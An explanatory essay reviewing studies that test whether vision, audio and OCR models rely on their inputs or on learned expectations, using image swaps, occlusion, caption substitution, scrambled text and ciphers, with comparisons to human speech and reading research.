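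Accuracy on single items only sets limits on the pair score. A model loses the most pairs if each wrong answer falls in a different pair, and the fewest if wrong answers fall in the same pairs, so the pair score lies between 2A − 1 and A, where A is the single-item accuracy. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) gives single-item accuracies for MMVP, a set of paired images that people can tell apart but a widely used encoder represents as nearly identical. One open model, Idefics3-8B, was right on 51% of the items, so its pair score could be anywhere from 2% to 51%.

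In 2017, Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2, a revision of a popular benchmark, by looking for a second image that was similar to the first but changed the answer to the same question. But the usual VQA v2 score counts each question separately, so a model can still score about 50% on the yes-or-no questions without using the images.

NaturalBench, from 2024, extends the pair to two images and two questions. Changing only the image or only the question changes the answer, so a model that ignores either can't get all four answers right. Random guessing gets all four right one time in 16. People succeeded on more than 90% of these groups, and leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, scored 50 to 70 percentage points lower. Those models are two years old, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. VLind-Bench, also from 2024, tests for reliance on priors using images that contradict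 common knowledge, and separately checks that a model can recognise the objects involved.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, applied the idea of matched images to medicine. They asked eight openly available systems whether a chest X-ray showed a named finding, such as fluid around the lungs. They then repeated each question with X-rays from two other patients, one for whom the correct answer was the same and one for whom it was the opposite. For the questions a system had first answered correctly, they measured how often it kept its answer when the correct answer was the same and how often it changed its answer when the correct answer was the opposite.

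| System | Kept answer, same label (%) | Changed answer, opposite label (%) | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (RAD-DINO) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The swap score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, computed on the questions that the system answered under both swaps. Correcting accuracy on the swapped X-rays for guessing, with a guess rate of 50%, gives the same result. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 61.35% correct on these X-rays, and (0.6135 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.227, or 22.7%. A system that gives the same answer regardless of the image gets a score of zero, even if the benchmark has far more positive cases than negative ones.

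LLaVA-Med-7B is such a system, since it answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some of its answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same (13.6%) as when it reversed (15.0%). Its answers depended on the image, but not in the way the task required, so they don't count as perception under the definition used here.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of these differences. A language model given only the text scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 91.8%. Three radiologists read 80 of those X-rays and scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering yes. On a set of 200 cases, half positive and half negative, two of the radiologists scored 82% and 86%, and the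 systems scored 50% to 73%.

Swaps also avoid a problem with removing the image. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen3 models answered "no" whenever they answered at all. Their accuracy on the noise was therefore the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. This accuracy reflects their default answer when there is no X-ray, and they may guess differently when given a real one.

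The method's weakness is that two patients' X-rays can differ in many ways besides the finding. WORD and WORK differ in one letter, but an X-ray with fluid around the lungs may also show other findings, medical devices, or signs that the patient was too ill to stand for the picture. A model could respond to any of these instead of the fluid. Lotfinia and colleagues partly checked for this by keeping only the swaps in which all the X-rays were taken from the same direction. On those cases, the four systems that used the image had swap scores from 16 to 34, so the viewing direction alone doesn't explain the scores. X-rays edited to differ only in the finding would be a closer match for Reicher's words.

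### Hiding the object in question

A tester can also alter a single image. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking*, mainly with POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. The seven open models they tested scored 94% to 98% with the full images. Without the images, Gemma-3-12B scored 57% and the others scored close to 50%. These blind test results imply that POPE depends heavily on the image, but the models still scored 76% to 81% with three quarters of each photograph blacked out.

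To find out how much the models relied on the object itself, Lan and colleagues took questions whose correct answer was yes and altered the object in three ways. They blacked out its exact pixels, blacked out a rectangle around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model still answered yes.

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
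|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Lan and colleagues count every yes to an altered image as a failure, but this is only fair in the last column. Blacking out an object's exact pixels leaves its silhouette, and a glove-shaped hole on a baseball player's hand is good evidence of a glove. Blacking out a rectangle removes the outline, but a glove could still be behind it, so yes is a sensible guess when the question is whether the photograph contains a glove.

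The two larger Qwen models seem to have inferred hidden objects from the scene but usually detected when the image contradicted the inference. They were the most likely to answer yes when a rectangle hid the object, but when something else replaced it, they answered yes about half as often as LLaVA-1.5-7B did. Judged only by the rectangle test, they would look the least dependent on seeing the object.

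Even so, the models still answered yes 27% to 63% of the time after the replacement, which is high for questions whose answer should now be no. Some of those answers may have been right, for example if the generator replaced one chair but left another in the background. The rest are errors that the surrounding scene would encourage.

An unchanged answer can also conceal a change in the model's preference. Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities of yes and no and found that hiding the object reduced the lead of yes even when yes remained the answer. Zhang uses such shifts to measure how much an answer depends on a region. A program picks out the main noun in the question, finds that object in the image, and blurs it. The Visual Sensitivity Index then compares the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, t, before and after the blurring:

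VSI = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / P_blur(t)]

The index is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Zhang calls a question insensitive if the index is below 0.05. With natural logarithms, the index would reach that limit if the probability of "yes" fell from 90% to about 78%, so the answer to an "insensitive" question can still shift noticeably.

Zhang tested six models on three benchmarks. Between 40% and 97% of questions were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. The average on POPE was 42%. Rates were usually highest on HallusionBench, which contains many charts and diagrams. The program has trouble finding the relevant part of a chart, so it probably blurred the wrong region in some of these cases.

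In a check on 200 questions, Zhang found that Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to blurring the relevant region on 41.5% of the questions, but insensitive to blurring the whole image on only 6%. On most of the questions where blurring the region had little effect, the rest of the image was enough to keep the model's probabilities steady. The figures above therefore don't mean that the models ignored the images.

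Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes this to similarities in how developers train image encoders. The photographs could also produce this pattern, because any competent model would predict a spoon on a kitchen counter with plates and forks.

Redundant evidence of this sort should lead to correct answers, and it often did. Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of POPE questions and on none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it was wrong on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive. Low sensitivity is therefore an unreliable warning of error. Answers that are both wrong and insensitive are more worrying. Zhang gives six examples in which three models misread a colour, denied a visible object or made a similar mistake with over 99% confidence, and blurring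 the relevant region had almost no effect. Since these answers were wrong, the models can't have been reading the correct answer from elsewhere in the images.

### Unchanged answers from experts

Lotfinia and colleagues also hid parts of X-rays, which let them compare the models with systems and people known to use the image. When they blacked out the rectangular region that radiologists had marked for each finding, MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers, Gemma-4-26B 29.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B 17.5%.

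The image classifier changed only 6.3% of its answers, one of the lowest rates, although it had the best swap score of all the systems and reads no question whose wording could give it hints. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system ignored the X-ray. The classifier must have used evidence outside the rectangle, such as the overall appearance of the lungs or a second affected area.

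Two radiologists did something similar when they viewed 100 X-rays with and without the rectangle, with instructions to judge from the rest of the image if it covered what they needed. One changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct, and the other changed 13.3%. Many of the rectangles were also poorly placed. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of 120, one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. In cases where the first reader considered the rectangle accurate, the share of correct answers that changed rose to 62.2% and 24.4% for the two readers, but they still kept many of their answers when the marked region was covered.

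A black rectangle can also change an answer regardless of what it covers. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated this effect by placing a rectangle of the same size at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest where possible, and otherwise in a far corner of the image. The mirrored position is the better control because it also covers part of the body, although it may hide real evidence when a disease affects both lungs. Subtracting the changes caused by the control rectangle leaves 19.8% for Gemma-4-26B, 18.2% for MedGemma-1.5-4B and 4.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Most of the Qwen model's apparent dependence on the marked region can therefore be explained by its response to a black rectangle elsewhere.

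Visible damage can also change how often a model answers "unknown". When Lan and colleagues added that option to POPE, Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of photographs that were mostly noise, 9% of photographs that were three-quarters black, and none of the questions without a photograph. All three conditions removed much or all of the evidence, so the differences must have come partly from how the input looked.

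The answers that changed under the rectangle also tended to be less confident. For Qwen3-VL-32B, average confidence was 82% on the correct answers that changed and 94% on those that didn't. A small loss of evidence can change an uncertain answer but may leave a confident one the same. The number of changed answers therefore depends on how uncertain the model already was, as well as how much it used the hidden region.

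### Replacing the image with a caption

When part of an image is hidden, it is often unclear how much information is lost. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the whole image with a caption, so readers can see what information remained. They used InternVL3-14B to caption each image, then gave eight open models the questions from nine benchmarks with either the image or its caption.

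In one example, an image shows a small yellow cube partly hidden behind another object, and the caption mentions a yellow object that "appears cylindrical or rounded". When asked about the object's shape, a model answered "a cube" when given the image and "a cylinder" when given the caption. The different answers show that the model used whichever input it had, and that the caption had lost the detail needed to answer correctly.

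Across all the questions, Fu and colleagues express the loss as a share of the accuracy with images:

caption substitution = (accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image

A value near zero means the caption was as useful as the image, and a negative value means the caption was more useful. In about a third of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image.

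Those benchmarks may still require visual information. On CountBench, which asks how many objects a photograph contains, the models averaged 78.6% with the images and 9.5% without them. Captions worked almost as well as images, but InternVL3-14B had already counted the objects when it wrote the captions. The test shows whether a verbal description preserves what a question requires, but it can't show that a model given the image would answer without using it.

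The same caution applies to the models that did better with captions. On MMMU, a benchmark of college exam questions, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored 45.3% with the images. The ratios that Fu and colleagues report imply that it scored about 47.6% with neither image nor caption and 57.2% with a caption. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls answers from its training and that its image encoder interferes. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because captions raised the model's accuracy by almost 10 points. Its accuracy with captions also nearly matched the 57.4% that the captioning model scored with the images. A simpler possibility is that InternVL3.5-30B-A3B could use the relevant visual information but was worse than the captioning model at extracting it.

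For comparison, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 58.0% with the MMMU images and about 55% with the captions. The two models have roughly the same number of parameters, so the difference is probably due to how their developers built and trained them. Fu and colleagues also found that larger models lost slightly less of their accuracy without images, about 68% to 70% for the largest and 73% to 74% for the smallest. This is weak evidence that larger models rely more on priors, because the averages give equal weight to benchmarks where the ratio is mostly noise, such as RealWorldQA, where the models scored 5.5% with images and 6.1% without.

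### How much of a recording a model needs

Sound unfolds over time, so a tester can cut a recording into pieces without adding black patches or other artificial marks. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept recordings on three benchmarks covering speech, music and other sounds. They first measured the text-prior rate, which is accuracy without the recording divided by accuracy with it. They left the recording out instead of replacing it with silence, because silence can itself affect a model's answers.

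The average text-prior rate was between 60% and 72% on the three benchmarks. Some questions can be answered without the recording, such as one that asks for the source of a "moo sound". But like the mirage scores for images, these ratios include lucky guesses. On MMAU, the models averaged 44.6% without the recordings and 68.6% with them. Random answers would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio from 65% to 45%. The corrected ratios on the other two benchmarks are 29% and 42%.

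Foo and colleagues then divided each recording into two to five equal parts and asked the same question about each part separately. They counted a question as needing the whole recording if the model failed on every part. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly with the full recording and wrongly without it, only 3.0% to 4.2% on average met this definition.

This method counts a fragment as sufficient too easily, since one correct answer on any fragment is enough. A model that picked at random among four options would get at least one of five fragments right 76% of the time. If all 14 fragments from the four ways of dividing a recording counted, it would get at least one right 98% of the time. Models don't make a new random choice for each fragment, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the share of questions that need the whole recording could be well above 4%.

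The average score over all fragments is more informative, because a lucky answer on one fragment no longer decides the result. Foo and colleagues divide this average by the score on full recordings to get a retention rate. That rate still includes correct answers that need no sound, so a clearer measure is the share of the improvement over text alone that remains. On MMAU's speech questions, the models averaged 39.5% without sound, 57.5% with half a recording and 67.2% with all of it, so half a recording preserved 65% of the improvement. For music, the three scores were 47.1%, 64.6% and 65.9%, so half a recording preserved 93%.

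If each answer depended on a single moment, only one of the two halves would contain it, and the halves would on average preserve about 50% of the improvement. Speech is fairly close to that figure, as one would expect if many questions depend on a particular phrase. Music is far above it, probably because a listener can identify a genre or an instrument from almost any part of a piece. The models may have perceived the music perfectly well, but only questions about something like the return of an opening theme would require them to follow a piece from beginning to end.

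## Reading printed text that context cannot predict

A tester can choose inputs that context does little to predict, rather than change them, so that most correct answers have to come from the inputs themselves. The gap between scores on predictable and unpredictable inputs measures how much context contributes. Hearing researchers based a standard test on this comparison in the 1970s, and two studies from 2026 apply it to models that transcribe printed pages.

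### Predictable and unpredictable words in noise

Kalikow, Stevens and Elliott (1977) developed the Speech Perception in Noise test, in which people listen to sentences against a babble of voices and report the last word of each, always a one-syllable noun. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.542J Answers for Spin test 10 dB* includes "The watchdog gave a warning growl", where the earlier words suggest the last one, and "The old man discussed the dive", where they don't.

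The revised version of the test uses each noun in both kinds of sentence. *Cortical Regions Activated by Spectrally Degraded Speech in Adults* gives the pair "Raise the flag up the pole" and "Bob could consider the pole". A listener who hears only the vowel of "pole" can probably complete the first sentence but not the second. Since the word is the same, its familiarity can't explain a difference in scores.

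Sentences can become less predictable as the world changes. The University of Nottingham's *Used to be a DIME, now a DOLLAR* describes a cloze test in which 240 people in the UK and US supplied the missing last words of the test sentences. The researchers ran it partly because some of the endings may no longer be obvious. A tester who uses old sentences without repeating the cloze test could underestimate how much listeners gain from context.

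### Putting the benefit of context in one number

The difference between the two scores is a poor measure of this gain, because a listener who already hears 95% of unpredictable words can improve by only 5 percentage points, however helpful the context is. *Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition* (Boothroyd and Nittrouer, 1988) proposed a measure that avoids this problem.

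They treat context as an additional, independent source of information about the word. Let p be the probability of recognising a word without context, and x the probability of getting it from context alone. The listener fails only if both sources fail, so

1 − p(context) = (1 − p)(1 − x)

The noise covers the rest of the sentence as well as the last word, so the context becomes less useful as the word becomes harder to hear. Boothroyd and Nittrouer assume that log(1 − x) is proportional to log(1 − p), which makes the right-hand side a power of 1 − p:

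p(context) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Solving for k gives

k = log(1 − p(context)) / log(1 − p)

If context has no effect, k is 1. If context raises the share of recognised words from 0.5 to 0.9, k is log 0.1 / log 0.5, or about 3.3, which means the listener does as well as someone with 3.3 independent chances to hear each word. With the same k, a listener who recognises 20% of words without context would recognise 52% with it, and one who recognises 80% would recognise over 99%. The gains are about 40, 32 and 20 points, but under the formula they all reflect the same amount of contextual information.

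To test the formula, Boothroyd and Nittrouer played four-word sequences to 40 students at several levels of noise. The sequences were random strings ("girls white car blink"), grammatical but odd sentences ("ducks eat old tape") or ordinary sentences ("most birds can fly"). At one noise level, the students recognised 35% of the words in the random strings, 47% in the odd sentences and 70% in the ordinary ones. Between random strings and ordinary sentences, k averaged 2.7, and it did not change significantly with the noise level. Grammar alone gave a k of 1.4, and meaning multiplied it by a further 2.0.

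In a separate experiment, 32 people listened to single-syllable words, some real and some invented. They recognised individual speech sounds better in the real words, with a k of 1.3. So a sentence helped people listening in noise much more than a familiar word did.

The formula implies that a listener who hears nothing of a word gains nothing from context. This is reasonable if noise covers the whole sentence but wrong if only one word is missing. If only the last word of the sentence about the baby's puckered face is blurred, a reader can still fill in "sour" from the other words. The value of k also doesn't show how context helps. Boothroyd and Nittrouer note that attempts to explain such effects as better guessing could not account for their size, so some of the benefit may come from hearing the word better.

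### Invented words and the guessing game

Reading tests often use invented words for a similar reason. A child who sees "vap" on a card can't recognise it from memory or work it out from a story, so they have to sound out the letters. If the child reads familiar words well but stumbles over "vap", they may be relying on memory or context more than on the letters when they read familiar words.

Researchers long disputed how much fluent readers rely on context. In 1967 Kenneth Goodman described reading as a "psycholinguistic guessing game". Lancaster University's *Psycholinguistic guessing game* summarises the hypothesis as two controversial claims, that children depend heavily on context to read new texts and that they learn to recognise a word by first guessing its meaning. Goodman's evidence came largely from people reading aloud. Goodman (1988), in *Reading Miscues*, describes a procedure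 for classifying the unexpected words they produce when a text is unfamiliar but coherent. A child who reads "pony" where the page has "horse" has evidently used context from the story. But such errors show what readers do when they fail to recognise a word, which may differ from how they read the words they get right.

Keith Stanovich proposed in the early 1980s that readers compensate for weakness in one skill by relying more on another. A poor reader who struggles to identify a word from its letters uses the rest of the sentence to help, while a good reader usually recognises the word before the sentence could help. On this view, good readers still use context to understand a text but depend on it less to identify the words. In an interview with Children of the Code, Stanovich recalls that he and Charles Perfetti changed how reading researchers thought about context effects.

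Bayes' rule leads to the same prediction, since expectations count for more when the evidence is weak. Van Os, Kray and Demberg (2022), in *Rational speech comprehension*, found that listeners relied more on sentence context when background noise made a particular speech sound harder to identify. A model given a less detailed image of a page should likewise lose more accuracy when the text becomes unpredictable.

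### Misspellings and random letters

The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-OCR to convert images of text into digital text, a task called optical character recognition. The model compresses a page into a small number of vision tokens, which represent the image numerically, and a language model writes the text from them. This compression may leave gaps that the language model fills by guessing.

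Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this by typesetting the text of 112 English pages as clean images. They then altered the text and typeset it again, counting the altered text as the correct answer. In one version they replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In two others they altered 10% of the words, swapping two letters in each word in one version and shuffling all the letters of each word in the other. The last version consisted entirely of strings of 2 to 10 random letters in mixed case.

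The table shows the average precision in three of the model's modes. Tiny uses the fewest vision tokens and Base the most.

| Text | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd replacements | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters throughout | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

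The model depended most on predictable text when it had the least visual detail, as Stanovich's account would suggest. Absurd replacements lowered the score by 11 points in Tiny mode but by less than one point in Base mode. Applying the formula for k to the first and last rows gives 9.6 for Tiny, 5.6 for Small and 4.0 for Base. For human listeners, k stayed roughly constant as the noise changed, but it fell here as visual detail increased, so context doesn't seem to help this model in the simple way the formula describes.

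Some of the errors look like corrections. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "ayreadl" as "already", undoing the swap of two letters. It transcribed "it won't all be eepetadr here" as "I won't be all expected here". The shuffled word was originally "repeated", so the model missed the original but produced an English word that shares most of the printed letters. In another sentence it turned "Squeaker" into "Square".

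The random-letter scores don't establish Liang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the model's reported accuracy in its compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". The fall from about 90% to 20% occurred only in Tiny mode, and even there the model may have read many of the letters correctly. Liang and colleagues don't define their precision measure, but if it counts whole words, one wrong letter makes a word wrong. A model that reads each letter correctly 76% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 19% of six-letter strings entirely right (0.76⁶).

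Their own example of random text suggests this matters. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "pWxZCks" as "piwZckus". If capitals are ignored, the answer has six of the seven letters in the right order, so it clearly depended on the page, but a whole-word score would give it no credit. Mixing capitals and lower case adds another difficulty, because "C" and "c" differ mainly in size and random text lacks the context that makes the choice predictable in ordinary text.

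The difference between the first and last rows may also be larger than the effect of guessing alone. In Reicher's experiments, people identified a letter better inside a word even when they couldn't guess it from the other letters. If something similar happens in DeepSeek-OCR, random text removes that help as well as the chance to guess.

Liang and colleagues ran 11 other systems on the ordinary and random pages. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that recognises characters in a separate step instead of having a language model write the whole page, fell only from 94.4% on ordinary text to 89.5% on random letters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model about a thousand times larger, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%.

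The contrast between the two kinds of system is less clear than this pair suggests. MonkeyOCR-3B, which Liang and colleagues group with the systems that convert images directly to text, still scored 80.0% on random letters. The only other traditional system, MinerU, scored 8.9% even on ordinary text because it misidentified the whole page as a single box, so the study's evidence in favor of traditional systems comes only from PaddleOCR-v5.

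### Scrambled Greek and Arabic

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, testing five open vision-language models and two traditional text recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, on Ancient Greek and Arabic. Three of the vision-language models specialise in transcription (LightOnOCR-1B, DeepSeek-OCR and olmOCR-2-7B) and two are general-purpose (Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B). Kraken's training data came from the same kinds of edition as those in the study, while Tesseract's was mainly artificial or modern print.

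On scans of real books, accuracy alone didn't separate the OCR engines, Kraken and Tesseract, from the vision-language models. Accuracy was measured by character error rate, the number of character edits needed to correct a transcription divided by the length of the true text. In Greek, Kraken and the vision-language model LightOnOCR-1B tied for the lowest median error rate, at 4.1%, while Tesseract, at 7.5%, did worse than all but one of the vision-language models. In Arabic, Kraken was best at 3.1% and Tesseract worst at 24.6%.

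The kinds of error differed more. When a vision-language model got the letters of an Arabic word wrong, the result was another real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken. In Greek the figures were 27.2%, 21.2% and 17.1%. These errors are harder for an editor to spot than nonsense words. But the two traditional recognisers, which have no language model writing the answer, also produced many of them, so a plausible wrong word doesn't prove that a model was guessing.

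Karamolegkou and colleagues typeset altered texts to control what the context could predict, and scored each system against what was on the page. One set of alterations reordered intact words, while the other moved letters but kept the word boundaries. Both sets started with small changes, such as swapping neighbouring words, or neighbouring letters within words, in 5% of cases. The most extreme version randomised the order completely, redistributing the letters of a sentence among words of the original lengths.

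The table shows how many percentage points the character error rate rose between the unaltered and most altered versions. Each figure is the median change across pages for Greek and across paragraphs for Arabic.

| System | Words reordered, Greek | Words reordered, Arabic | Letters scrambled, Greek | Letters scrambled, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Tesseract | 0.0 | −0.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
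| LightOnOCR-1B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 0.2 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 42.5 | 26.2 |

Scrambling the letters raised the error rate by 10.6 to 42.5 points for the vision-language models and by 2.5 to 6.1 points for the traditional recognisers, so the two ranges don't overlap. Different initial error rates don't explain the gap, since on the unaltered Greek pages, ignoring accents, Qwen3-VL-8B had a median error rate of 6.6% and Tesseract 5.5%.

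Reordering the words destroyed the sentences but had almost no effect. Boothroyd and Nittrouer's listeners benefited much more from sentences than from familiar words, but they were listening in heavy noise. The printed words here were clear, so the rest of the sentence could add little. Whatever caused the errors on scrambled letters must therefore work mainly within words, on familiar spellings and letter sequences.

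### Measuring how much an error depends on the image

A wrong word that fits the language could be a guess or a misreading. To tell the two apart, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured what they call image gain for each token, or piece of text, in a model's transcription. They ran the model over its own transcription twice, with and without the image, and compared the probabilities that it gave to the token it had written:

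gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

A gain of zero means that the token was just as probable without the image. With natural logarithms, a gain of 2 means that the image made it about 7.4 times more probable. The measure requires access to a model's probabilities both with and without the image, which was possible for three of the seven systems. These are the median gains on the scans of Greek books:

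| Model | Correct text | Wrong accent or letter variant | Different Greek word | Latin letters for Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.12 | 1.88 | 2.04 | 4.10 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 5.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 1.30 | 1.97 | 5.14 |

When olmOCR-2-7B substituted a different Greek word, the image typically raised the wrong word's probability by a factor of only about 1.2. The preceding text was almost enough to produce the error by itself, as expected of a contextual guess. Qwen3-VL-8B also wrote fluent Greek words that weren't on the page, but the image typically raised their probability by a factor of about 7, so something in the image led the model to them.

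Comparisons within the same page support this difference between the models. Wrong words had a lower gain than wrong accents for olmOCR-2-7B, by 0.31, but a higher gain for Qwen3-VL-8B, by 0.68. The difference for Qwen3-VL-2B was small enough to be chance. In Arabic, wrong words had a lower gain than wrong accents and letter variants in all three models, but the image still made the wrong words about 4 to 34 times more probable.

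People also make errors that depend on the input. In *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, Van Os, Kray and Demberg (2021) found that most of their listeners' wrong answers sounded like the spoken word but were not close to the meaning of the sentence.

A low gain doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored the image. If a token already has a probability of 90% without the image, its gain can't exceed 0.11, however carefully the model reads. This is probably why correct text has low gains in the table. The preceding text can also carry information from the image, because the model used the image to write it. Once the model has read the first half of a word, it may not need the image to complete the rest.

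Conversely, a model can misread text badly and still have a high gain. In Greek, the highest gains were for errors in which the model wrote Latin letters that resemble the Greek ones. These answers depended on the image, but not in the way the task required.

Neglect of the image is at best a partial explanation for the models' errors. If it caused most of them, giving the image more weight should help. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried this with M3ID, a method that raises the score of each possible token in proportion to how much the image supports it. M3ID lowered the two Qwen models' median error rates by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic.

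### Are odd strings simply harder to see?

The image gains come from scans of real books, so they can't explain the errors on scrambled letters. A model may replace an odd string with a likelier one, but it may also see odd strings less well. The part of a model that processes images learns from pages of real text, so it could become better at recognising common groups of letters than rare ones. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect this sensitivity to unfamiliar sequences.

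The traditional recognisers' results rule out the simplest form of this explanation. Kraken's small increase in errors shows that the scrambled letters were legible. Kraken was also trained on real text, so training on real text doesn't by itself make a system fail on nonsense. The advantage doesn't come only from Kraken's experience with similar editions, because Tesseract lacked that experience and still coped better than every vision-language model. In Arabic, where a letter's shape depends on its neighbours, scrambling changes the shapes as well as the order. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured these changes and found that they didn't consistently predict the loss of accuracy.

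The comparison can't establish why the vision-language models did worse, since they differ from traditional recognisers in more than their use of a language model. They also process images differently, and the researchers shrank any page of more than about one megapixel before giving it to them. Losing fine detail would have little effect on words that the model can recognise from their overall shape, but it would make random strings harder to read. Traditional recognisers can also use context. Both of those in the Greek and Arabic study process letters in sequence and can learn which letters tend to follow others.

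When the letters were scrambled, the larger Qwen3-VL model's error rate rose by 16.9 points in Greek and 10.6 in Arabic, compared with 42.5 and 26.2 for the smaller model. If strong expectations were the main problem, the larger model might be expected to do worse, because it has more capacity to learn which words are likely. Weak reading of the letters explains this difference more naturally, though a weak reader may also rely more on expectations, as Stanovich argued about children.

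The form of the errors could provide better evidence. Poor vision alone would seldom turn "ayreadl" into exactly "already", but it could easily turn "pWxZCks" into "piwZckus". DeepSeek-OCR made both errors, so poor vision and guessing from context probably each account for some of its mistakes. Liang and colleagues give examples like these but no count, so the proportions are unknown.

Even a model that writes "already" may have seen the misspelling. People who copy out a text often correct its misprints, and a model may do the same unless the instructions forbid it. Karamolegkou and colleagues told the Qwen models to transcribe each page "exactly as it appears", but they gave DeepSeek-OCR only its standard prompt, "Free OCR."

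Invented words like those in children's reading tests would help to separate the explanations, because they are unfamiliar but follow familiar spelling patterns. Liang and colleagues' absurd replacements, which include some invented words, come closest to this. In Base mode, they lowered DeepSeek-OCR's score by less than one point, while random letters lowered it by 36. With enough visual detail, then, the model could read words that made no sense in context, but it had much more trouble when the letters stopped forming familiar patterns. Comparing a page of only invented words with a page of the same letters in random order would show how much of that trouble comes from losing those patterns.

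## Decoding ciphers and scrambled words

A model that transcribes random letters badly may be guessing, or it may be unable to read unfamiliar strings in the image. Cipher tests largely rule out the second explanation, because the model receives the message as typed text and can decode it by an exact rule.

In a shift cipher, the sender replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 1, "the cat sat" becomes "uif dbu tbu", and the reader decodes this by moving each letter back one place. Decoding nonsense takes the same steps, so the likelihood of the hidden sentence should not affect accuracy.

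In Bayes' rule, P(encoded text | sentence) is 1 for one sentence and 0 for every other, so a sentence's prior probability should not affect the answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that it would still influence language models. A model that has learned the decoding rule imperfectly cannot rule out every wrong sentence, and its training in predicting the next word then favours the more probable of those that remain.

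To detect this kind of guessing, testers vary how likely the hidden text is. Removing the input would not reveal it, because no model can guess a whole sentence without a message. Blind accuracy would be about zero, and the correction for guessing would change nothing. Given a message, though, the model could still use its prior to fill in letters it failed to decode.

### Likely and unlikely sentences

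McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with less likely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). They encoded the sentences by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, a cipher people use on internet forums to hide spoilers. OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

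One wrong word makes the whole answer wrong, which magnifies the difference. For a ten-word sentence with independent errors, these scores correspond to getting about 93% and 82% of the words right.

A lack of information about individual letters probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 decoded likely sentences better than unlikely ones. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, but GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 ordinary words, and a general weakness with letters would affect likely and unlikely sentences alike. Likelihood also mattered when there was nothing to decode. When asked to reverse the order of the words in a list, GPT-4 succeeded 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one.

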